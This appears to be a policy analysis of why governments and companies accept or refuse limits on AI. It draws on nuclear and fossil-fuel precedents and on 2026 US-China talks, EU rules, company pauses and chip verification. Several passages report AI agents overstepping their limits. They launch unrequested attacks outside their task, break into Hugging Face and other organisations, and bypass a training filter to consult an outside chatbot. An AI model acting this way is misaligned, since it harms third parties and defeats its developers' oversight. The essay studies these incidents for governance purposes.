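Companies are investing heavily in AI. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77 percent from 2025. That is more than 2 percent of annual US GDP, though the companies spend some of it abroad and some on things other than AI.

AI use is growing more slowly. The share of American firms that use it rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A year earlier the figure was 27 percent. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 percent.

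Estimates of the future gain vary widely. Amodei thinks AI companies and their suppliers might earn about $3 trillion a year. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 0.55 percent in total over ten years, a figure that Dasdan mistakenly reports as annual growth. Acemoglu made his estimate before the latest models appeared, so it may be too low. Even so, losing fossil fuels tomorrow would largely stop an economy, while losing AI would reduce its output somewhat and its investment a great deal.

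AI may already matter more to science than to the wider economy. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, and warned that some of the others could contain errors. AI has done less well at research that needs more judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

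In September 2026, OpenAI for the first time placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at the "Critical" level of its risk scale for cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested an early version with some safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported that this version completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29 percent of simulated runs. An earlier model did so in 6 percent.

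Military dependence on AI is harder to measure, because armed forces keep much of their work secret. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) lists uses that states were exploring, including target recognition, intelligence analysis, cyberattacks and battle planning. Hickey judged that armed forces had adopted general models only to a very limited extent, though that judgement is now two years old. Drone numbers are a poor measure of this dependence, since people still pilot most drones remotely.

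### The advantage states expect

States may be competing less for what AI does now than for what they expect it to do. A paper by OpenAI describes a hypothetical scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, and the missile submarines that the United States is now building might no longer be able to hide. A government could start preparing for this even if it didn't think it likely.

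The two-state example shows why. If a lead in AI is worth only 1 today (a = 1), with b at 2 and h at 3, a state gains nothing by breaking a limit. A 10 percent chance that the lead will bring a further 90 raises a to 10 and the threshold for restraint to 0.69. With a 2 percent chance, the threshold is 0.31. *Why AGI is not like climate change* points out that beliefs about such a payoff can drive a race whether or not they are true.

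Expectations can also change faster than dependence. After a few disappointing years, a government might become less hopeful about AI and accept a limit it had refused before, whereas a country that depends on oil would still need it even if its government's views changed. But countries come to depend on AI as their companies and armies build it into their work.

Investors and governments may come to depend on AI before most of its users do. Amodei writes that data centres already account for a substantial part of American economic growth, which ties the government's political interests to the companies' financial ones. He says even simple measures have failed because so much money is at stake. This is how the centrality claim works within a country, and it can hold even if AI never delivers what its investors expect.

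### What outsiders can observe

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general models at a given time, requires many advanced chips. Hickey notes that satellites and other sensors can detect large data centres by their heat, water use and power consumption. The largest one operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to the research group Epoch AI. That is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Outsiders can also track the machines that make the chips, because only the Dutch company ASML produces the most advanced kind and it has few customers.

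Observers cannot tell what a data centre is for by looking at it, because the same chips can train a model, run one for millions of customers or simulate the climate. Dasdan points out that an owner could also attribute heavy power use to cryptocurrency mining or cloud services. Algorithms leave no physical trace. A finished model consists of numbers called weights, stored in files small enough to copy or steal unnoticed. A state could then fine-tune a civilian model for military use by training it further on a smaller set of specialised data, which costs far less than training a new model.

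Hatz reports two limits to the popular comparison between chips and uranium. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones would be harder to detect, and nothing in the nuclear field resembles the release of a model's weights. She also reports the more hopeful view in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that verification could become no harder than the problems states have already solved for nuclear weapons, if they focus on chips and prepare the methods early. These views are compatible because the largest new training runs are hard to hide, even though a copied model is easy to hide.

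Inspectors could learn more from inside a data centre, but they might also learn how a company's algorithms work. According to Hickey, testing models that are already public would reveal few secrets, since anyone can do it. Unreleased and military models are more sensitive. The data used to fine-tune such a model might include reconnaissance photographs, and test results could show a rival where it fails. Inspectors would also struggle to confirm which model a weapon uses, because its owner could change the software after they left.

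### Telling military from civilian models

Hickey rates how easily outsiders can distinguish civilian from military uses at each stage of developing and deploying a model. He rates this very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for chips, medium for software and high for hardware such as weapons. The uses also become harder to distinguish as models become more general. A model that helps doctors diagnose patients could also help medics decide which wounded soldiers to treat first, and one that answers customers' questions could also analyse intelligence. These ratings mostly support Vaynman and Volpe's forecast that AI will fall into the dead zone, but military hardware is an exception.

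More general models could also make it harder for a state to signal limited aims. The American Aegis system, for example, can defend against short- and medium-range missiles but not long-range ones. Hickey reports that Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because it would do little against Russian missiles. A general model that learned to predict the path of a medium-range missile might also predict the path of a longer-range one. But the interceptors would probably still need new hardware, which outsiders might see.

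Hickey suggests measuring the overlap by how much military capability improves when civilian capability improves. If a 10 percent civilian improvement brought a 9 percent military improvement, rivals would have to treat almost every commercial advance as a military one. In 2024 he thought the ratio was low, partly because models were too unreliable for many military tasks. He expected the ratio to rise as models improved, especially in scientific and engineering research, where civilian and military models are likely to be similar.

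In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) argues that rivals find a country's civilian AI more threatening when the state can direct private companies or when civilian and military industries are closely connected. He uses this to help explain why the United States moved from blocking particular Chinese buyers to restricting advanced chips for all of China. Kot acknowledges that a single case is limited support for a general theory. If he is right, a government could make its AI look less threatening by changing how it deals with its companies, without changing the technology.

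### The three technologies side by side

| | Nuclear weapons | Fossil fuels | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Military gain** | Can destroy an enemy state | Power armies, but limits bring little fear of a rival's lead | Growing in cyber operations and intelligence, with a decisive lead possible but unproven |
| **Economic gain** | Almost none | About four-fifths of the world's energy | Huge investment, with modest measured gains so far |
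| **Scientific gain** | Small | Mostly indirect | Direct, especially in mathematics and biology |
| **Leading actors** | Two states with about 86 percent of warheads, nine in all | Dozens of producing countries | A few companies, mostly in the United States and China |
| **Observability** | High for missiles, lower for stored warheads | High, through fuel records | High for large data centres, low for models and their purpose |
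| **Substitutes** | Conventional weapons for some purposes | Increasingly cheap for electricity | People and older software for most current tasks |
| **Agreement about the danger** | Wide | Wide among scientists, weaker among governments | Weak |
| **Speed of change** | Decades | Decades | Months |

In some rows of the table, fossil fuels look harder to govern than AI. Far fewer actors lead in AI than produce fossil fuels, and no economy depends on AI as much as it depends on energy. AI stands out because it may offer both a military lead and a large economic benefit.

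The two-state example shows how much combining a military lead with an economic benefit could matter. With h at 3, the threshold for restraint is 0.54 for a technology with only a military lead (a = 10, b = 0), 0.67 for one with only an economic benefit (a = 0, b = 5), and 0.92 for one with both (a = 10, b = 5). This supports the inference that AI will be the hardest to govern, but only if all three technologies are equally dangerous. Raising h to 12 for the technology with both advantages lowers its threshold to 0.14.

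Governments are far from agreeing that AI is that dangerous. Hatz reports that AI has produced nothing like the shared alarm that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Bremmer thinks the American and Chinese governments each fear the other's lead more than any harm AI might do to their own societies. Experts also disagree about which harms to worry about. Bremmer worries more about people misusing AI than about systems escaping human control.

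AI differs from nuclear weapons and fossil fuels in how fast it is advancing, although estimates vary. Bremmer wrote that the computation used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for a decade. Hickey cites a doubling about every ten months between 2015 and 2022, or about 2.3-fold a year. Even at the slower rate, training computation would grow about 64-fold during a five-year treaty negotiation.

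AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes AI's strategic value as continuous, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not. This could help negotiators by letting them divide a deal into small steps, which was hard to do when the United States had a nuclear monopoly. But it also leaves them without an obvious point at which to set a limit.

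### Why AI may be easier to limit

Only a few companies can build frontier models, so limiting these models might require the consent of only those companies and two governments. Similarly, the two superpowers wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A limit on the leading developers alone would stop working once others caught up, and the others are not far behind. Many of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers can't recall weights they have released, and users can remove the safeguards. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best closed model scored 58 in September 2026, while Xiaomi claimed about 46 for its leading open-weight model. Nobody can reliably convert that gap into months. The leading group can also change quickly. As recently as 2024, Hickey wrote that every company producing frontier models was American.

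A more concentrated industry would not necessarily be easier to govern. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, warns that a decentralised market makes it harder to control access to powerful AI and to coordinate on safety. But it also warns that a dominant provider could become too big to fail, which would weaken the government's power over it.

Governments can control advanced chips, as they can uranium, because chips are physical goods and their supply is concentrated. However, better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Dasdan cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a strong reasoning model in early 2025. He says the model needed far less computation to train. Advanced chips also have so many civilian uses that restricting them holds back the whole economy.

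The United States and its allies also dominate the chip supply, so China might see a limit based on chips as an attempt to make their lead permanent, much as Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan. A state that expects to lose access to chips has more reason to make its own, which would gradually weaken control of the supply.

AI could also harm its own developer, making the developer's lead worthless. Dasdan adds that nobody knows who will win the race, and that rivals may soon copy or steal whatever the winner builds. Even the current leader might therefore do better under a shared limit.

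This works only if developers believe it, and Dasdan admits that they may not. According to *Why AGI is not like climate change*, the risk that a state's own AI will destroy it deters less than nuclear retaliation because the risk is uncertain and disputed. The first serious harm may also fall on someone other than the developer. In July 2026, for example, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to METR, a group that evaluates AI systems.

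Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is evidence that a developer will give up some revenue when it doubts its control over a model, although shelving one release costs much less than ceasing to compete with other developers.

### AI as a whole and particular uses

AI is a whole field, more like electricity than like nuclear weapons, which are a single application of a technology. Few people want governments to limit all of AI. States accepted inspections of civilian nuclear plants even while they were building more warheads, so they might accept limits on some uses of AI and refuse them on others.

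A state would gain little from letting an AI model make nuclear launch decisions, and could endanger itself, so centrality should be a small obstacle to a ban. But rivals could not easily check each other's software. A model that helps amateurs make a dangerous pathogen is of little use to a great power and threatens every country. Autonomous weapons offer a larger military gain, and although their hardware is visible, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the decision-making is automated.

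Training the largest general models probably offers the greatest expected advantage of any AI activity, but it is also among the easiest to detect. The centrality claim predicts that states will resist limits on this training most strongly, while the verification view suggests that it is one of the better places to start setting limits.

Hickey thinks limits on weapons are more practical than limits on the models inside them, because developers are deliberately making models more general. His proposal would not affect most of AI's economic value, but it would do little about dangers from the models themselves.

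Governments can also treat some models differently. In 2023 an American executive order required developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and it set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

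## Which AI agreements have been reached and which refused

If the centrality claim is right, governments and companies should accept limits on AI that take away little of their advantage and refuse limits that take away a lot. The verification view instead predicts agreement where compliance is easy to check, and the danger view predicts it where both sides fear the same outcome. About two years of agreements and refusals provide a test of these predictions. Many of the agreements are brief statements, so the test also has to account for how much each one requires.

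### Promises between Washington and Beijing

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting. Neither had announced any plan to give that decision to a machine, so they gave up almost nothing by agreeing. The statement provided for no inspections and left both armed forces free to use AI to analyse warnings of an attack or recommend a response.

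Under President Trump, the US agreed with China in May 2026 to hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each side alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out American controls on chip exports.

After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had specified which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the agreement more generally, saying the leaders had agreed to make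 good use of dialogue on AI and to prevent its misuse, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

The channel does not restrict what either country may build, but a government that uses it to report an incident may reveal what its models can do or where its defences are weak. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. He also said that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought the two countries might not be able to achieve much more than these limited results. He argued that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up.

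Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower statement from the same interview, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

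A rule covering every military decision could affect air defences that fire faster than a person can react, and drones that keep attacking after an enemy jams their radio link. But one covering only the start of a major operation would change very little, because people already make that decision. The United States is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that in September the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

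No Chinese official appears to have confirmed the military part of the understanding. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026), the declaration the three leaders issued that day dealt mainly with nuclear war, fuel supplies, UN reform and the immunity of officials.

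Even a written rule would be hard to check. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person who approves every recommendation within seconds is involved in the decision, but an outsider could not tell whether that person had exercised any judgement.

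Bessent's explanation of the understanding closely fits the centrality claim. He said it had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead in the AI race. Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Frudd reports that Trump told a reporter he was open to reasonable regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Politicians' public remarks are imperfect evidence of their motives, but both men distinguished limits that would affect the race from those that would not.

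### Slowing down and chip controls

The American government has rejected a slowdown. After Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He later said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

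China's position is less clear. Its foreign ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering", but his essay had called for both global pacing and keeping advanced chips from China. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a state newspaper, the Global Times, described the essay as a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. These replies show that Beijing rejects a slowdown that would preserve an American lead, but not how it would answer a proposal for equal restraint, which neither government appears to have made publicly. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". He did not suggest a slower pace.

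Meanwhile, the United States has tightened the chip controls it introduced in 2022. Bessent said in November that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, the company's second tier. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. China could restrict minerals that American manufacturers need, such as gallium and germanium.

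Chip controls limit only the rival, so they are not a form of mutual restraint, but they do show what the United States will give up to stay ahead. Nvidia assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its August forecast for the next quarter, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates* (2026). In this case Washington put relative gains first, sacrificing economic value to protect its lead over a rival.

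The controls may already be pushing China to make its own chips. Bessent said this was why China was ordering few H200s, though he thought China was probably many years behind. Trump also acknowledged that if the United States did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves".

### European law and an American accord

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 shows that governments can agree to binding rules. But the 27 countries it covers already share courts and an executive, the European Commission, that can punish violations. China and the United States share no such institutions.

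Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw the model from the European market and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

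The Act exempts AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The centrality claim would predict this exemption, but EU countries have also long treated national security as their own responsibility, even where no valuable technology is involved.

The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. New duties were due to start in August 2026 for companies that use AI for purposes such as hiring, and in August 2027 for companies that build it into products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Starting in December 2026, the law that made this change also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

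New bans on uses that bring no country an advantage fit the centrality claim, as do delays to rules that burden European businesses. But the EU did not delay its duties on the most capable models, which offer the greatest expected advantage. This may be because American and Chinese companies make most of these models, so the duties burden Europe relatively little. The delays also had a practical cause, since the technical standards for complying with the rules were not ready.

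The United States, which has more leading developers than any other country, chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Its value will depend on what the auditors can see and whether the companies act on what they find.

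The centrality claim seems to explain why a country that leads in AI would choose weaker rules than one that does not, but it fits California less well. California depends more on the AI industry than the rest of the country does, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there. Yet in 2025 it passed a binding law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. These demands are modest for companies this large. Party politics may explain the difference between California and the White House better than dependence on AI does.

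### What companies promised and what they paused

Anthropic pledged in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it weakened that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new condition excuses Anthropic from pausing when a pause would harm the company most.

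The verification view explains this change better than the danger view does. A company that cannot confirm what its competitors are doing has less reason to expect them to match its restraint. The danger view does not easily explain the change, because Anthropic had not become less worried. Seven months later, its chief executive warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down.

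Companies did, however, pause some of their work that summer. For two weeks in August, OpenAI suspended the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It did both after discovering that its own agents had probably carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

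OpenAI went further in September, when it said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Tool use means letting a model act through other software, such as a web browser. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links the decision to an agent that bypassed a filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead links the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards.

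In his September essay, Amodei asked for something harder, a slower pace across the industry. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among the companies, and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

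The companies made specific commitments about evaluators but none about pace. An evaluator with good access could expose a company's mistakes, but would not by itself make the company slower than its competitors. In September, three of the four AI leaders Grace named in her argument for a coordinated pause publicly supported slowing down, but their support did not produce a schedule or a limit on training.

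### Whether the pauses cost the companies their lead

A two-week pause is short even in AI. Epoch AI's measure of the best models' capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about half a point every two weeks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, scored 17 points higher than GPT-5 had a year earlier. The August pause did not stop all of OpenAI's progress, and even if it had, the loss would have been small compared with that gain.

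Rankings also show little immediate damage from the pauses. On 7 September, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at the top of Artificial Analysis's index with a score of 53. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 and took the lead within weeks of the company disclosing its own pause. Press Trust of India traces OpenAI's broader pause to an incident only two days before that release, too late to explain why OpenAI lost its share of first place.

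OpenAI probably lost more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It is unknown how the model would have ranked or how much revenue it would have brought in. Investors do not seem to have lost confidence immediately. The day after the decision became public, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. But OpenAI may not get that valuation, and the negotiations may have begun before the pause.

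These pauses show that companies can accept a stop of a few weeks, particularly when their main competitors are also holding back some work. A year-long pause would be much harder. At Epoch AI's rate, a developer that stopped completely for a year while its competitors continued would fall about 14 points behind, nearly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### How the cases compare

The ratings in the following table are judgements. The danger column refers to what the people making each decision appeared to believe.

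| Limit | Cost to advantage | Ease of checking | Perceived danger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launches | Very low | Very hard | High | Joint statement in 2024 |
| US–China incident channel | Low | Hard, because silence may mean that nothing happened | Moderate | Agreed, with terms undefined |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Low in the narrow version | Very hard | Moderate | Spoken understanding, known from American accounts |
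| Slower frontier development | High | Moderate for large training runs, hard for other work | Disputed | Rejected by Washington, no equal offer to Beijing |
| EU duties on the most capable models | Low for most members | Moderate, through documents and tests | Moderate | Binding |
| EU duties on high-risk uses | Moderate for European companies | Moderate | Moderate | Binding but delayed |
| White House Accord | Low | Depends on auditors' access | Moderate | Signed but voluntary |
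| Anthropic's original pause pledge | High without a lead | Hard for outsiders | High | Weakened |
| Company pauses in 2026 | Low to moderate | Hard for outsiders | High after the incidents | Carried out |

These ratings fit the centrality claim well. Limits that required little sacrifice went ahead, and the two that required a large one did not survive in full. But anyone rating the sacrifices now already knows the outcomes, so circular reasoning is hard to avoid. Bessent's military understanding, for example, counts as a small sacrifice only in its narrow version. If the two governments later adopt the broad version and apply it to drones and air defences, the agreement would become evidence against the claim.

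The verification view seems weaker, since governments accepted several limits that they could not check. However, the 2024 statement needed no inspectors, because neither government would gain much by secretly breaking it. All three views can explain both the statement and the failure to agree on a slowdown, because slowing down would mean giving up a lot, rivals could not check all of it, and the governments disagree about the danger.

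The companies' decisions distinguish better between the views. Anthropic weakened its pledge while its leaders still considered the danger serious, which favours the centrality claim or the verification view over the danger view. OpenAI's pauses favour the danger view, because the company stopped work on valuable models without a promise from its competitors to do the same. However, OpenAI faced an unusually direct danger, since its own agents were escaping its control and could have exposed it to lawsuits and regulation. That is a different problem from the one a government faces when deciding whether to trust a rival.

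The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Eight weeks later he announced joint guardrails with Xi. AI had not become less valuable in the meantime, so its value cannot explain the change. A greater sense of danger might explain it, since KJZZ reports that growing technology outages had put him under pressure. But he had also just suffered losses in the midterm elections, and the guardrails had no terms, so they may not be a real change of policy.

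Nine cases are too few to separate three overlapping explanations, and the cases are not independent. The company pauses, Amodei's essay, the incident channel and the White House Accord all came within eleven weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. Alarm at the attack may have influenced all of them, and its effect could fade. It took years to learn whether states would keep the nuclear treaties, and most of these commitments are only months old.

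The record also contains no case of a limit that would require major sacrifices from both Washington and Beijing but would be easy to check and address a danger they both recognise. Such a case would best distinguish between the views, but neither government has publicly proposed one.

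## What each view implies for limiting AI

Researchers and campaigners have drafted strict limits on AI, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has proposed any. The drafts' chances of success depend on what is blocking agreement. Better inspection devices won't change the mind of a government that refuses to give up its lead, and a government that doubts the danger has little reason to want inspections.

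### If advantage is the obstacle

The simplest response is to ask only for limits that give up little of AI's value, such as a ban on AI models that help amateurs make pathogens. Governments could accept such limits now, but these wouldn't restrict the most capable models, and some would be hard to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a comparison with the INF Treaty, under which inspectors could identify a banned missile by measuring neutrons from its warheads. Nobody has a comparable way to measure what harm an AI system might do. The lack of one matters less for uses where neither side would gain much by cheating.

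Negotiators could also reward restraint. In the two-state example, the threshold for restraint was 0.92 for a technology with both a military lead and an economic benefit (a = 10, b = 5, h = 3). If an agreement gave each state another 3 a round, perhaps through shared medical models, and a state that broke the limit lost this from the next round on, the threshold would fall to 0.75. But the reward has to be something the state can't get by itself, so the United States would be harder to reward than a country with few chips and no leading developer.

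A state can deny the technology to a rival without the rival's consent. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports the researcher Haydn Belfield's view that American chip controls have been mostly successful. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire because the rival develops its own chips faster. Denial also doesn't restrain the state that imposes it, which is a weakness if AI is dangerous to everyone.

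### A non-proliferation bargain

Belfield has proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under such a bargain, states without frontier AI would presumably agree to forgo the largest training runs and admit inspectors in return for reliable access to advanced chips and models. Most of these states couldn't afford such runs anyway, so they would give up little today. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, finds that many developing countries already care more about access to AI than about writing their own rules for it.

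These states might still refuse, because whoever controls their access could use it to put pressure on them. Engineers have proposed chips that slow down or stop unless an authority regularly renews their licence. Ansari points out that the IAEA cannot switch off a country's reactors remotely, and expects many states to find such a power over their chips unacceptable. Some engineers suggest requiring several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details.

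The nuclear bargain, which promised disarmament without a deadline, is also a discouraging precedent. An AI version that let the leading states keep training larger models would be at least as unequal. The other states might also give up more, because frontier AI, unlike the bomb, could add a great deal to their economies. Unless China had helped write the bargain, it could offer chips or models on easier terms to states that stayed out.

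### A lead or a threat in place of a treaty

Some strategists propose that, instead of seeking an agreement, a state try to stay far enough ahead of its rivals to have time to develop AI carefully. It would not need other states' permission, but its rivals would have a strong reason to catch up. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that great powers threatened by a rival's lead have sometimes started preventive wars.

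*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and a state that expected this would have little reason to try. The rivals would start with covert methods or cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

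MAIM could work between enemies who would never sign a treaty, and *Against racing to AGI* accepts that MAIM would slow both sides. But the more a lead in AI is worth, the more reliable the threat of sabotage must be. Suppose a = 10, b = 2 and h = 3, and sabotage leaves a state that breaches the limit with no gain and a loss of 5. A successful breach would gain it 9, so rivals need at least a 64 percent chance of stopping the project to make the attempt unprofitable. If the lead is worth 100, they need a 95 percent chance.

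*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives three precedents: the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states will sabotage a dangerous project. They are weak evidence that two states can restrain each other for years by threatening sabotage, because in each case only one side sabotaged the other, and North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

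Deterrence also depends on monitoring. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that deterrence would be stable only if each side could monitor the other's projects well enough and disrupt them. According to *Against racing to AGI*, better surveillance could make covert sabotage harder, and developers could learn to resist cyberattacks. Missile strikes would then be the only credible threat, and a mistaken judgement about a rival's progress could start a war.

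### If checking is the obstacle

To verify an agreement on large training runs, inspectors would have to establish how many AI chips exist, where they are and what they have been used for. New chips are the easiest to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and that only three companies make the specialised memory they need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a registered data centre.

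Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell investigators where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for about 15 percent of the chips.

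A chip can help prove its location by answering coded messages from computers at known sites. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that the network needed for this would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using checks on exported chips, such as live video tours directed by an auditor, as a trial for wider agreements.

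The harder task is to confirm what the chips did without exposing secrets. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept a treaty that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights. One proposed method would let a developer prove what it trained without handing them over:

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model and records which data it used. It gives inspectors a short code computed from each file. The code reveals nothing useful about the file but would no longer match if anyone changed it.
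2. Inspectors later pick a few stretches of the training run at random. A small computer cluster that both sides trust repeats them and checks that the results match.
3. Power meters or other sensors estimate how much work the whole data centre did. If the declared runs account for only 70 percent of it, the developer has to explain the rest.

If a developer had faked 5 percent of the stretches, and repeating a faked stretch always exposed it, checking 50 at random would catch the developer 92 percent of the time. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting data and code designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem. Nobody has built the trusted clusters either. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips without a processor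 that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to check that record against the developer's claims.

Ansari rates 20 hardware-based methods by how close they are to use. The table shows some of them.

| Task | Usable now | Needs more engineering | Needs research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding chips** | Trade data, power monitoring | Chip registries, location checks by software | Location hardware that resists tampering |
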